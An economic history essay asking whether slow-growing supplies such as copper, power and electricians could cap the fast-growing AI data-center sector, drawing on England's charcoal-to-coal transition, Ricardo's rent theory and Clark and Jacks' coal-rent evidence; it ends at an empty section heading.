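# Old-economy resource constraints on a fast-growing new sector

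## How a slow-growing economy can hold back a fast-growing sector inside it

Sometimes one part of an economy grows much faster than the rest, as British iron and cotton did from the late eighteenth century and as the industry that builds and runs artificial intelligence is doing now. Such a *new sector* at first depends on the slower-growing *old economy* for its energy, materials and land, and for most of its workers. How far a sector can grow while it depends on the old economy is an old question in economic history, and it is now a practical one for AI. If the old economy can increase its supplies by only 2 or 3 percent a year, it is hard to see how the new sector can keep growing by 30 percent a year.

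A fast-growing industry can double its orders far sooner than its suppliers can double what they deliver when those supplies take years to grow or build. English ironmasters faced this limit in 1750. Their ironworks burned charcoal made from coppice, woodland that regrows from the stump after each cutting. According to the Historical Metallurgy Society's *The supply of fuel for post-medieval metal industries*, charcoal burners wanted wood of 8 to 14 years' growth. Running a single furnace and forge indefinitely took 4,000 to 5,000 acres of coppice in the Weald of south-east England, and 13,000 acres in the Forest of Dean, where the furnaces were larger. Builders of data centers, which house the computers that AI runs on, face a similar limit in 2026 because they need power plants, electricians and copper. The average copper mine takes 17 years from discovery to production, according to S&P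 Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026).

### Growth modes

A *growth mode* is a long period during which the world economy doubles at roughly regular intervals. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted two models to 54 estimates of world output reaching back to two million B.C. One model adds up several exponential curves. The other combines an older mode x and a newer mode y as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), where the power a sets how abruptly the newer mode takes over.

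| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, combined by power | Became the largest part (sum / power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million B.C. in both |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4700 B.C. / 4856 B.C. |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none | 1730 / none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 1903 / 2020 |

The 58-year term has no obvious counterpart in history. Hanson thought it helped the simple sum approximate a slow transition, and he preferred the second model, which does not include it.

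Farming and industry must both have started tiny. A sector that doubles every 15 years was about a thousandth of its present size 150 years ago. Hanson notes that farming populations had been multiplying for several millennia before farming outweighed hunting, and that the number of scientific journals was already doubling every 15 years from about 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Nobody watching total output would have noticed this early growth, because the economy's growth rate is the average of its sectors' growth rates, weighted by size. If a sector makes up 1 percent of the economy and grows 30 percent a year, while everything else grows 2 percent, the whole economy grows only 2.28 percent.

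A small sector can also increase its purchases more easily. A sector that uses 1 percent of a country's charcoal can double its purchases if total supply rises by 1 percent, or if everyone else gives up about 1 percent of theirs. Once it uses 30 percent, doubling its purchases takes extra charcoal equal to 30 percent of total supply. Fast early growth is therefore weak evidence of how fast the sector will grow later.

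AI already uses a larger share of some inputs than of others. The US national accounts have no line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, so its share of the economy has to be estimated indirectly. Its purchases are easier to count. Morgan Stanley forecasts that data centers will use 740,000 tonnes of copper in 2026, about 2.1 percent of world demand, and close to a million tonnes in 2027, according to SMM's *AI Data Centers as a "Super Engine" for 2026 Copper Demand* (2026). If their copper use kept growing at that pace, about 35 percent a year, it would equal all of 2026 world demand in about 13 years. S&P Global estimates that data centers, not all of them for AI, already account for 5 percent of US electricity demand and that their share will rise to as much as 14 percent by 2030.

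Hanson warns anyone extrapolating growth curves that many processes grow much faster than the economy, but almost all of them slow down when they run up against the size of the economy as a whole. Only very rarely does one change the economy so thoroughly that everything starts growing at the new pace. In Hanson's model, a higher fitted power means a sharper transition. The transition to farming was sharp (a power of 2.4) because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labor. The transition to industry was slow (0.094) because better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology in turn improved farming. If Hanson is right, the old economy was still slowing total growth in 2000. Industry's own doubling time in the model is 6.3 years, and Hanson attributes the observed figure of roughly 15 years to a transition that was only half complete.

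If the same model's pattern holds for one more transition, output in the next growth mode would double about every one to two weeks. During a single 17-year mine project, the mine's customers would double their output several hundred times. This suggests either that the extrapolation is unreliable or that such an economy would have to make almost all of its own inputs.

The data behind all of this are thin. For most of the period, the estimates of output come from estimates of population, and in a later blog post, Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the data on the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor". David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) models the same history as one continuous acceleration, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. On Roodman's preferred estimate, a world economy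 ten times larger grows about 3.5 times as fast. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, allows that either reading, distinct growth modes or continuous acceleration, could be right. The choice matters less here than it might seem, because ironworks and data centers are identifiable businesses that buy from slower-growing suppliers under either reading.

### Some terms from economics

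A *fixed factor* is an input whose total quantity investment cannot increase. Britain's land area is the usual example. A *reproducible input*, such as a power plant, is one that investment can increase, though perhaps slowly. The economic historian E. A. Wrigley argues that dependence on land capped every economy before coal. Energyskeptic's *Book review of Wrigley's "Energy and the English Industrial revolution"* quotes a passage in which he makes the same distinction, saying that capital and labor, unlike land, could expand to match demand. A reproducible input often depends on a fixed one. An English landowner could grow more coppice, for example, but only on land that then grew no wheat.

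*Supply elasticity* is the percentage rise in the quantity supplied when the price rises by 1 percent. If the price of charcoal rises by 10 percent and woodmen supply 2 percent more that winter by cutting some trees early, the elasticity is 0.2. It might reach 1 or more if landowners have a full cutting cycle to extend their coppices, so a figure for supply elasticity means little without a time span.

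*Cost share* is the fraction of a sector's total cost spent on one input. Munro (2012), in *The Revolution in Metallurgy*, gives the accounts of a furnace that made 360 tonnes of pig iron a year around 1720. Its annual costs were £2,054, of which £1,459 (71 percent) went on charcoal and only 3 percent on furnace labor. If the ironmaster changed nothing, doubling the price of charcoal would make iron 71 percent more expensive to produce, while doubling the furnace workers' wages would add only 3 percent.

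The ironmaster would try to substitute other inputs, and the *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily he could. If copper becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to aluminum and builders respond by using 3 percent less copper relative to aluminum, the elasticity is 0.3. Because the price rose by more than the use fell, copper now takes a larger share of what builders spend on the two metals. A scarce input's cost share grows when the elasticity is below 1 and shrinks when it is above 1. S&P Global considers further substitution for copper difficult because engineers have already made most of the feasible replacements.

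*Rent* is what the owner of a scarce resource receives above the minimum needed to bring the resource into use. Workers can earn rent as well as landowners. An electrician who would do a job for $40 an hour but gets $120 earns $80 an hour in rent. When the price of a fixed factor rises, the whole increase is rent because the supply can't grow, whereas a higher price for a reproducible input gives producers a reason to make more.

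### Dearer, slower or capped

In Abilene, Texas, a local electrician said that one firm lost 42 electricians in a day and that data centers were paying at least three times what local subcontractors paid, according to 金融时报's *高薪抢工，美国数据中心建设告急* (2026). The pay multiple is one person's estimate. Homebuilders in the town face higher costs and longer schedules, and *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) describes the same pressure on homes and businesses more widely.

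A shortage like this does not by itself show that AI is hitting its limits, because shortages can end in very different ways. Suppose a sector is growing at 30 percent a year when an input runs short. The input may simply cost more, which reduces profits and lowers growth to, say, 28 percent. Growth may instead drop to 10 percent for five years while suppliers build, then return to 30. Or the sector may meet a *cap*, where its growth falls to the 3 percent a year at which the input itself is growing, and stays there. After twenty years, the sector is 139 times its original size in the first case, 82 times in the second, and 1.8 times in the third. All three cases begin with rising prices and longer waits, so the news from Abilene is not enough to tell which one AI faces.

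Expensive charcoal may have limited English iron output between the 1580s and the 1730s, but smiths still came to use far more iron by importing it from Sweden and Russia, where wood was plentiful. In Munro's figures, the price of charcoal at Westminster tripled over those 150 years, while consumer prices in general rose 55 percent. English pig-iron output grew about 0.4 percent a year, from 15,200 to 27,500 tons. Annual imports of bar iron, the refined metal that smiths worked, rose from 1,700 to 34,600 tons.

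Historians also disagree about how scarce English wood was. Munro accepts that the idea of a national "timber famine" is badly exaggerated and sees a regional problem that became serious only from the 1640s. The Historical Metallurgy Society stresses that coppicing made many woods a renewable resource. This is evidence against the charge that ironmasters were destroying their own fuel supply, but a wood with a constant yield still cannot supply a growing demand for fuel.

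### The constraint argument

To show that the old economy will cap a new sector, and not merely charge it more or keep it waiting, takes four premises:

1. The new sector needs inputs that it does not make.
2. The supply of those inputs grows slowly.
3. Nothing replaces them well.
4. The new sector cannot take over producing them.

The conclusion that the new sector's growth falls to the rate of its scarcest input follows only if all the premises are true.

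The supply of a resource to a new sector can grow much faster than the total supply for as long as the sector can outbid other users, as data centers have been doing in Abilene. A sector that buys 2 percent of the world's copper, for example, can still draw much more of it away from other users. Slow growth in the total supply limits the new sector only when the sector already buys most of that supply, or when the remaining users will pay as much as it will.

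Replacement has to include using less of a material, as well as swapping it for another. A designer who gets the same work out of half the copper has in effect replaced the other half. If such savings continue year after year, output can keep growing faster than the input.

A fast-growing sector can add to the supply of a scarce input by producing more of it, but not by buying an existing source. An ironmaster who bought a wood collected the rent on it but had no more wood than the previous owner. Some data-center companies are turning to building their own power supply. Wilden (2026) reports in *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans* that Bank of America analysts expect data-center demand to exceed planned utility capacity by more than 100 gigawatts through 2030, and expect more on-site gas generation and batteries as a result. A company that generates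 its own power no longer waits for the utility, but it has to buy turbines and gas, so it still depends on the old economy one step up the supply chain. To end that dependence, the new sector would have to produce every input in the chain whose supply grows slowly.

A long list of shortages does not cap the sector's growth unless a single input meets all four conditions at once and continues to meet them. Utilities may be slow to supply electricity, for example, but a data center may be able to generate its own. Copper may be hard to replace, but the sector may still be able to outbid other buyers for years.

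The history of charcoal shows how hard it is to judge in advance whether a slow-growing resource will hold back an industry. In 1745 an observer could reasonably have argued that wood would limit English iron production, since ironmasters needed it for charcoal, it grew slowly, and the supply of land was fixed. The one known substitute was coke, which is coal baked to drive off its impurities. Abraham Darby had been smelting with it since about 1709, but his iron at first cost around £7 a ton, compared with £5 to £6 at some charcoal furnaces, and it needed extra refining. Munro reports that from the 1720s through the 1740s, English ironmasters built 22 new charcoal furnaces and no new coke furnaces. Coke therefore seemed a poor substitute for charcoal. In the 1750s, as coke got cheaper and charcoal kept getting more expensive, ironmasters began to switch.

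## The limit that land set on pre-industrial economies

The ironmasters of 1750 competed with almost everyone else in England for the same land. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, Wrigley (2010) calls all economies between the first farmers and the age of coal *organic economies*, because their food, most of their energy and nearly all of their raw materials came from plants, directly or through animals. In his view, better techniques and institutions could delay the limit that land set on these economies but never remove it.

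### Living on a year's plant growth

The sunlight that falls on the United Kingdom in a year carries about as much energy as 23 billion tons of coal. Plants turn only 0.1 to 0.4 percent of it into growth, according to Wrigley's *The Path to Sustained Growth* (2016), or "less than 0.5%" according to his VoxEU column, *Opening Pandora's box* (2011). Wrigley estimates in the book that all the plants in England and Wales might have stored the equivalent of 56 million tons of coal a year. People could use only a small part of that. Much of the land was too high, too steep or too thin-soiled to farm, and in Elizabethan times perhaps 30 percent of the arable land lay fallow each year.

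Human and animal muscles did most of the work, and muscles run on food. A man needs about 1,500 kilocalories a day to stay alive. If he eats 2,500, he has at most 1,000 left for work, and if he eats 3,500 he has 2,000, so 40 percent more food doubles the work he can do. The same arithmetic applies to horses and oxen. Wrigley cites a comparison from Mexico in the 1930s, where growing a hectare of maize by hand took 1,140 hours of labor. Using oxen cut human labor by two-thirds, to 380 hours, but took 200 hours of work by the animals, which needed land to feed on.

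Pre-industrial economies got their heat from wood. According to Warde's *The organic economy* (2024), firewood supplied roughly half of all the energy that Europeans used before the Industrial Revolution. Brewers, dyers, brickmakers and glassmakers all burned it. Even making metal required land, because smelting and working a ton of bar iron used about 30 tons of dry wood. Wrigley calculates that 30,000 square miles of woodland, more than a third of Britain, would have supported only about 650,000 tons of bar iron a year. By the first decade of the twentieth century, Britain was making 10 million tons of pig iron a year.

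Producing more of one product therefore tended to mean producing less of another. Thomas More complained in Tudor times that sheep "swallow down the very men themselves", because wool was taking land away from corn. Warde (2025), in *The rise of coal*, explains that landowners cleared woods when food prices rose, since farmland then earned a higher rent. A wood survived only if it earned as much as the fields around it, so higher food prices also raised the price of fuel.

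Large towns also had the problem of distance. Wrigley estimated that late seventeenth-century London would have needed about 1,250 square miles of woodland to keep warm without coal. Carters would have had to collect wood from all over that area, and their horses would have needed still more land for fodder. A coal mine takes up very little land, and ships could carry the coal from the Tyne to the Thames.

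Although the number of acres was fixed, farmers could get more out of each one. Between the late sixteenth and early nineteenth centuries, English farmers raised their wheat output per acre by about 170 percent, partly through better yields and partly by leaving less land fallow. That was still only 0.5 percent a year, and Wrigley doubts that any fully settled organic economy ever kept its total output growing even that fast for long. In practice, land limited growth to the slow rate at which farming improved.

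### Why Smith and Ricardo expected growth to stop

The economists who lived through the early Industrial Revolution did not think it could last. Smith argued in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776) that when merchants put more capital into the same trade, competition drives down its profit, and that the same happens across a whole country as its capital grows. Eventually a country would acquire the "full complement of riches" that its soil, climate and situation allowed, and both wages and profits would then be very low. Smith thought Holland was approaching this point. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley, 2003) reports that Smith's evidence was the interest rate at which governments could borrow, which was 2 percent for the Dutch and 3 percent for the English.

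David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) explains more exactly how land would bring this about. It starts with three grades of land on which the same labor and capital produce 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter is eight bushels). While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays rent for it. Once population growth forces farmers to plough the second grade, a farmer does equally well working that land rent-free or paying 10 quarters to use the best. Competition among farmers therefore raises the rent on the best land to 10 quarters. When farmers move on to the third grade, that rent rises to 20. Corn would cost just as much if landowners gave up all their rent, because its price has to cover the cost of growing it on the worst land in use.

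The chapter *On Profits* shows how farming worse land affects wages and profits. Ten men on the best land grow 180 quarters of wheat, which the farmer sells at £4 each for £720. Each man earns £24 a year and spends half on three quarters of wheat and half on everything else. That leaves the farmer a profit of £480. If the next ten men, on worse land, can grow only 170 quarters, the price must rise until 170 quarters also sell for £720, and the laborers need higher money wages to buy the same amount of wheat. At a price of p pounds a quarter, the wages of ten men are 120 + 30p pounds, and the farmer's profit is 600 − 30p pounds.

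| Wheat grown by the last ten men (quarters) | Price per quarter | Wages of ten men | Profit | Rent on the best land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | £4.00 | £240 | £480 | £0 |
| 170 | £4.24 | £247 | £473 | £42 |
| 160 | £4.50 | £255 | £465 | £90 |
| 150 | £4.80 | £264 | £456 | £144 |
| 140 | £5.14 | £274 | £446 | £206 |
| 36 | £20.00 | £720 | £0 | £2,880 |

Profits fall slowly at first. When the last ten men produce 22 percent less wheat than the first ten, the farmer has lost only 7 percent of his profit. The rate of return drops a little faster, from 16 percent to just under 14, because the farmer's stocks of grain and animals also become more expensive. When wheat reaches £20 a quarter, everything left after rent goes to wages.

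A manufacturer loses just as much as the farmer. If he employs the same ten men and sells £720 worth of hardware, he too must pay them £274 instead of £240 when wheat reaches £5.14, and he can't charge more, because making the hardware takes no more labor than before. For a new sector, the most important part of Ricardo's argument is that scarce land could hold back even an industry that used hardly any land, by raising the price of food and therefore the wages it had to pay.

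Investment would end long before profits reached zero, since nobody invests without expecting a return. In one of Ricardo's examples, the capital in use grows by 5 percent while wheat rises from £4 to £6, and total profits fall from £48 million to £44.1 million. Laborers get more money but can buy less with it. Ricardo concludes that landowners would be "the only real gainers".

Ricardo's mechanism gives the direction of change but not its timing. He chose his numbers only as an illustration, and he named several things that could delay the outcome. Wages might start high enough that their buying power could fall somewhat. Better farming would remove the need to use the worst land, and a country that imported its food freely could accumulate a great deal of capital before its profits fell much.

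England had been escaping this limit for two centuries. Wrigley points out that the population doubled between 1600 and 1800, from 4.2 million to 8.7 million, while the number of people working on farms hardly changed and the country still grew most of its own food. In Belgium, the farm workforce grew faster than farm output, as Ricardo would have predicted. Fast-growing towns encouraged better farming, which explains part of England's escape. Wrigley thinks better farming alone would not have been enough, and that coal made the decisive difference.

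### Coal in the energy accounts

The table gives Wrigley's estimates of yearly energy use in England and Wales, in terajoules. One terajoule is about the heat from burning 34 tons of coal.

| Decade | Food for people | Feed for draught animals | Firewood | Wind and water | Coal | Total | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 14,860 | 21,100 | 21,490 | 750 | 6,930 | 65,130 | 11% |
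| 1600–9 | 19,190 | 21,430 | 21,810 | 1,090 | 14,540 | 78,060 | 19% |
| 1650–9 | 26,080 | 27,700 | 22,200 | 1,780 | 39,060 | 116,820 | 33% |
| 1700–9 | 27,330 | 32,780 | 22,480 | 2,350 | 84,000 | 168,940 | 50% |
| 1750–9 | 29,730 | 33,640 | 22,560 | 4,110 | 140,810 | 230,850 | 61% |
| 1800–9 | 41,810 | 34,290 | 18,540 | 13,760 | 408,680 | 517,080 | 79% |
| 1850–9 | 67,800 | 50,090 | 2,240 | 26,060 | 1,689,100 | 1,835,300 | 92% |

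The figures for people and animals include everything they ate, even what they needed just to stay alive, so the figures overstate the useful work that muscles did. Most of the growth in wind power came from sailing ships.

Energy from all sources other than coal grew 2.5-fold over the three centuries, while England's population grew 5.5-fold. Some of that gap arose because people stopped burning wood once coal was cheaper. But even if firewood use had stayed at its peak, non-coal energy would have grown far less than the population.

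Coal use grew about 244-fold, but slowly, at an average of 1.9 percent a year. Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* gives about 1.7 percent a year up to 1800, and the table implies about 2.8 percent for the next half-century. These rates are far below the 30 percent a year that a new sector might reach today. Coal became so important because its use kept growing for three centuries, while the supply of firewood, on Warde's estimate, grew by perhaps 0.1 percent a year until it peaked in the mid-eighteenth century.

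The table also suggests that the theoretical limit on plant growth was a long way off. Food, fodder and firewood in 1700–9 came to about 5 percent of the 56 million tons of coal equivalent that plants might have stored. The true share was higher, because the table leaves out timber, wool, leather and the grass that sheep and beef cattle ate. Even so, the main constraint on England was how much useful produce the farmers and woodmen of the time could get from an acre, which could improve only slowly.

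### The woodland that coal replaced

Suppose the people of the 1850s had wanted the same heat from wood. A ton of good coal gives about 29 gigajoules, so the coal in the table comes to about 58 million tons a year. (Mines in England and Wales actually produced about 65 million tons. Exports, or coal that gave less heat, could account for the difference.)

To estimate how much woodland it would have taken to replace coal, Wrigley assumes that an acre cut no faster than it regrows yields 1 to 2 tons of dry wood a year, and that two tons of dry wood give as much heat as one ton of coal. An acre then replaces between half a ton and one ton of coal a year. At the upper figure, replacing England's coal in 1800 would have taken 11 million acres, more than a third of the country. In *The Path to Sustained Growth* Wrigley uses the lower figure, which doubles the area. England and Wales together cover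 about 37 million acres. The next table applies a range of yields to the coal of the 1850s.

| Yield assumed | Dry wood per acre (tons a year) | Coal replaced per acre (tons a year) | Woodland needed (million acres) | Multiple of England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate for early modern forests | 0.8 | 0.4 | 146 | 3.9 |
| Wrigley's lower figure | 1 | 0.5 | 116 | 3.1 |
| Wrigley's upper figure | 2 | 1 | 58 | 1.6 |
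| Best forests in northern Europe today | 3.2 | 1.6 | 36 | 1.0 |

Even with the best modern yields, the forest would have taken up practically the whole country and left no room for food.

Because coal use was growing, a higher yield would only have postponed the problem. At half a ton of coal per acre, the forest needed to replace coal would have covered all of England and Wales by about 1815. Doubling the yield to one ton per acre would have delayed this by 25 years, to about 1840.

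The other assumption, about heat, is less settled. Warde writes that a ton of completely dry firewood holds about as much heat as a ton of coal, which would halve every area in the table. But the measurements Wrigley cites, 4,200 kilocalories per kilogram for dry wood and 8,000 for coal, support the two-to-one ratio, and firewood was seldom completely dry. Even if Warde were right, Wrigley's upper yield would mean planting 29 million acres, more than three-quarters of the country.

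Warde estimates the area another way. By 1800 people were using about ten times as much coal as wood, and about a tenth of the country was wooded, so replacing the coal would have required covering all of England with trees. In Wrigley's table the ratio of coal to wood for 1800–9 is 22 to 1, which suggests estimates of how much wood people burned are uncertain by a factor of about two.

All of these calculations assume that people would have wanted the same amount of heat at any price. Without coal, they would have burned much less fuel and made less iron, glass and brick. The woodland figures are good evidence that the heat used in the 1850s could not have come from English and Welsh trees. They can't show how much poorer the country would have been without coal, or how far it could have relied on land abroad through imports, and historians disagree about both.

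### Heat and mechanical power

For a long time coal could replace wood as a source of heat, but it could not provide the power to pull a plough or a wagon. It replaced wood most easily where a barrier kept the smoke away from the product, as in a salt pan or a dye vat. By 1700 it was the preferred fuel in almost every trade that burned fuel in quantity, with the major exception of iron smelting. But there was still no machine to turn heat into motion, so people and animals supplied most mechanical power, and growing their food and fodder took land.

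Coal mines also faced this limit. Miners were digging below the water table, and horses, windmills and waterwheels could not keep a mine dry below about 90 to 150 feet, according to the historian Michael Flinn, whom Wrigley quotes. Most of Britain's coal lay deeper. Flinn concluded that British mining could scarcely have expanded if drainage had not improved after 1700.

The steam engine got past this limit because it ran on the coal it helped to extract. Early eighteenth-century engines of Thomas Newcomen's design burned 45 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. They turned less than half a percent of the coal's heat into work, making them about as inefficient as photosynthesis. Such an engine made sense only at the pithead, where coal cost almost nothing. James Watt patented a much more economical design in 1769, and a century after Newcomen's early engines, a Watt engine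 needed about a twentieth as much coal for the same work.

Steam power still took another half-century to become common outside mining and cotton. By one estimate, all the steam engines in British industry in 1850 had no more than 300,000 horsepower, and even in 1870 steam engines burned only about 30 percent of the coal mined in the United Kingdom. The number of horses kept growing. Draught animals ate almost 50 percent more in the 1850s than in the first decade of the century, and land transport depended mainly on animals fed oats and hay until the railways came.

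Digging coal also remained manual work. A miner produced roughly 200 tons a year in the seventeenth century and 300 in 1851. At those rates, output in England and Wales required about 12,000 miners in 1700 and more than 200,000 in the 1850s. The coal industry's need for workers from the old economy therefore grew almost as fast as its output. It could keep drawing them because the coal each miner dug in a year in the 1850s replaced 300 to 600 acres of woodland.

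### Why growth did not stop

Wrigley thinks it is more important to explain why growth continued after the Industrial Revolution began than why it started, since all earlier experience suggested that it would end. Most histories of the period try to explain how growth began.

Later research on national income has made his question more interesting. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per head rose 87 percent between 1760 and 1831. Wrigley reports that Nicholas Crafts's 1985 figures put the rise at only 29 percent, or less than 0.4 percent a year. If Crafts is right, there was hardly any sudden take-off. But by the early nineteenth century the English population was growing about 1.7 percent a year, fast enough to double in just over 40 years. In a long-settled organic economy, growth like that should have pushed farmers onto worse land and made people poorer,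 yet people became slightly better off.

Wrigley attributes England's early success to markets, specialization and better farming, much as Smith would have, and credits coal with making that success last. In an organic economy, each step of growth makes the next one harder because it uses up land that the next step needs. With coal and steam, growth could make further growth easier. More coal paid for better canals and pumps, which made coal cheaper to move and easier to reach.

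Wrigley uses the Netherlands to show what might have happened otherwise. By the 1670s only about 40 percent of Dutch workers were in farming, a level England reached around 1800, and Dutch industry burned large amounts of peat. Growth then stalled, and the share of people living in towns fell from 33.9 percent in 1700 to 29.5 percent in 1800. This fits the idea that even a very successful organic economy levels off, but it is weak evidence that energy was the reason, since Wrigley himself says that shrinking peat reserves were not the main cause of the Dutch decline.

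Unlike coppice, coal also runs out. Wrigley therefore saw coal as postponing the limit on energy rather than removing it, though the delay was long enough to change the world economy.

He claims that growth could not have continued without coal or some other energy source free of the limits on plant growth. He does not claim that coal was sufficient, so his argument is consistent with medieval China burning coal without having an industrial revolution. An organic economy that kept growing for centuries at the pace of nineteenth-century England would count against his claim.

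## Whether coal removed the land limit

England had coal when it industrialized, so nobody can observe how its economy would have developed without it. Economic historians have instead tested Wrigley's argument one part at a time. The argument makes three claims, some of which could be true even if others are false: a shortage of land was limiting England's growth before 1800, coal eased that limit, and growth would have stopped without coal.

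### Wages and population before 1800

If land limits an economy, each extra worker adds less output than the one before, so wages should fall when the population grows and rise when it shrinks. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) reports a clear pattern of this kind in English records. Plague and other causes halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. Wages fell again as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. This suggests that the English had not learned to produce more from the same land and labor.

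The three economists turned this pattern into an estimate of productivity. In their simplest model, output is A × Z^α × L^(1−α), where A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land and L is the number of workers. Employers hire until the last worker adds just enough to cover the wage, so

log wage = constant + log A − α × log L.

The estimate of α, 0.70, comes from the Black Death, which killed so many people that little else can have moved wages as much between the 1340s and the 1360s. At that value, doubling the number of workers would cut the wage by 38 percent if nothing else changed. Any lasting change in wages that population does not explain counts as a change in productivity.

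A version of the model that includes capital puts productivity growth at zero from 1250 to 1600, about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

On these estimates, the doubling of England's population between 1600 and 1800 would by itself have cut real wages by about 40 percent. Rising productivity over the same period, with the extra capital it made worthwhile, would alone have raised them by almost 70 percent. The two effects nearly cancel, which is consistent with the actual path of real wages, which recovered only somewhat in the seventeenth century and stagnated in the eighteenth. Limited land still held England back considerably in those years, but it did not cap output, which kept growing along with the population.

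The date of 1600 is uncertain. The simple model gives only a 60 percent probability that productivity growth began before 1640. An older series by the economic historian Gregory Clark conflicts more seriously with the finding, since it implies that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of the difference to an error in Clark's 2010 version, which created a false drop of more than a fifth between 1540 and 1550.

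Fuel prices also suggest that land was scarce. *Directed Technical Change and the British Industrial Revolution* (Stern, Pezzey and Lu, 2020) shows that charcoal became much more expensive while the real price of coal stayed fairly stable.

England was not running out of trees, however, and Warde thinks coal spread simply because it was cheaper wherever transport was good. Miners could dig it for most of the year, it needed no drying, and it held far more heat per wagonload than wood, much of which was water and air.

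### Land after 1760

From 1760 onward, Bouscasse and colleagues also had data on land rents and capital, which let them estimate how much land still mattered. If it had mattered as much as before, the rapid growth in workers and machines would have driven rents up sharply. Rents rose only modestly. The model therefore infers that α, the percentage by which output would rise with 1 percent more land, fell from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860. (The starting value is below 0.70 because the fuller model counts capital separately.)

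This changes the history of productivity a great deal:

| Assumption about land | Productivity growth per decade, 1600–1800 | Productivity growth per decade, after 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| As important as ever | 3% | 16% |
| Less important after 1760 | 2% | 5% |

If land had kept its old importance, the population boom after 1760 should have sharply lowered wages. Wages rose instead, so a model that holds land's importance (α) constant can explain them only with a huge acceleration in productivity growth. A comparison of the two rows shows that about three-quarters of this apparent acceleration disappears when α is allowed to fall.

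Bouscasse and colleagues credit steam power and cite Wrigley's energy table, although their model has no coal in it. Their estimates are good evidence that something loosened the land limit, but evidence that it was coal has to come from other sources. Rents would also have lagged if Britain had imported more of its food and raw materials, or if workers had moved from farming into trades that used little land. Steam is unlikely to explain the early part of the fall. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimates that steam engines supplied only 35,000 of the 170,000 horsepower installed in Britain in 1800, and still less than half of the total in 1830. Coal burned for heat is a better candidate for those decades.

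### What coal rents reveal

Clark's work on coal with David Jacks is the main quantitative case against Wrigley. In *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* (2007), they assembled new series for the rents landowners received for coal, the price of coal at the pithead and at market, and the price of firewood. They concluded that coal output expanded mainly because demand grew, that it could have expanded at any time before 1760, and that owning the coal contributed a negligible amount to English incomes. An earlier version, *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, sets out the calculations in detail.

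Output from the north-eastern coalfield grew 12-fold between the 1740s and the 1860s, while the pithead price rose by a little under half after inflation. There may always have been plenty of coal that miners could reach at about the same cost, or the remaining coal may have been much harder to reach and better techniques made up the difference.

Clark and Jacks reasoned that they could tell which was true from landowners' behavior. A landowner with a shallow seam could leave the coal in the ground, and would do better to wait whenever he expected the margin on a ton (its price minus the cost of digging it) to grow faster over the next year than money invested elsewhere. Owners who expected coal to become much harder to dig, and so much more expensive, would have held theirs back unless they were already getting a high rent. In a simulation with steeply rising costs, rents in the 1740s come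 to 3.5 shillings a ton, or 42 percent of the price at Newcastle.

Actual rents, from more than 200 leases, were far lower:

| Decade | Leases | Pithead price (shillings a ton) | Average rent (% of price) | Range (% of price) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1740s | 11 | 4.68 | 13.5 | 5.7–29.8 |
| 1770s | 10 | 6.30 | 10.9 | 9.0–15.0 |
| 1800s | 28 | 9.74 | 9.6 | 5.4–19.4 |
| 1820s | 41 | 10.66 | 8.5 | 5.3–15.9 |
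| 1840s | 10 | 8.48 | 10.0 | 7.1–12.5 |
| 1860s | 5 | 10.72 | 7.5 | 6.0–8.8 |

The percentages don't quite match the rents the same paper gives in shillings. The average rent for the 1740s, 0.32 shillings a ton, is 7 percent of the pithead price, not 13.5 percent. Both figures are far below 42 percent, so the argument still holds.

An alliance of coal producers paid landowners to keep their mines shut. It spent £300 a year to keep St Anthony's colliery, close to the Tyne, out of production from 1734 to 1776. The alliance would not have needed to pay an owner to wait if everyone had expected the coal to become much more valuable.

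Clark and Jacks believe that coal output had been easy to expand all along. Mining productivity grew by only about 0.1 percent a year, against 3.1 percent in cotton textiles. Adjusted for inflation, the price of coal in London fell from 36 shillings a ton in the 1740s to about 21 in the 1860s, but the savings came from cheaper shipping and lower taxes. Mining averaged only 1.6 percent of GDP, so if its productivity had never improved, English output in the 1860s would have been 0.2 percent lower. Without the revolution in textiles, output per head would have been at least 23 percent lower.

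They then asked how much England would have lost without its coal:

| Scenario | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| English landowners receive no coal rents | 0.1–0.2% of national income |
| All coal comes by sea from a nearby country | 3.9% of GDP |
| Europe has no coal, and households burn imported wood | up to 2% of GDP by the 1860s |
| Europe has no coal, and industry burns as much energy as before | at least another 4% of GDP |

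The first two losses are small because between a fifth and a third of English coal already travelled by sea, and the Dutch could buy Tyne coal for little more than people in much of southern England paid. The scenario without any European coal is much more speculative. Clark and Jacks suppose that England, which had too little land to grow the firewood itself, would have imported wood from the Baltic and Canada at about twice the cost of coal, while iron-making and other industries that needed a lot of heat moved abroad. *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014) reports that the published article puts the total loss at no more than 4 percent of GDP.

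### Why low rents help Wrigley's case

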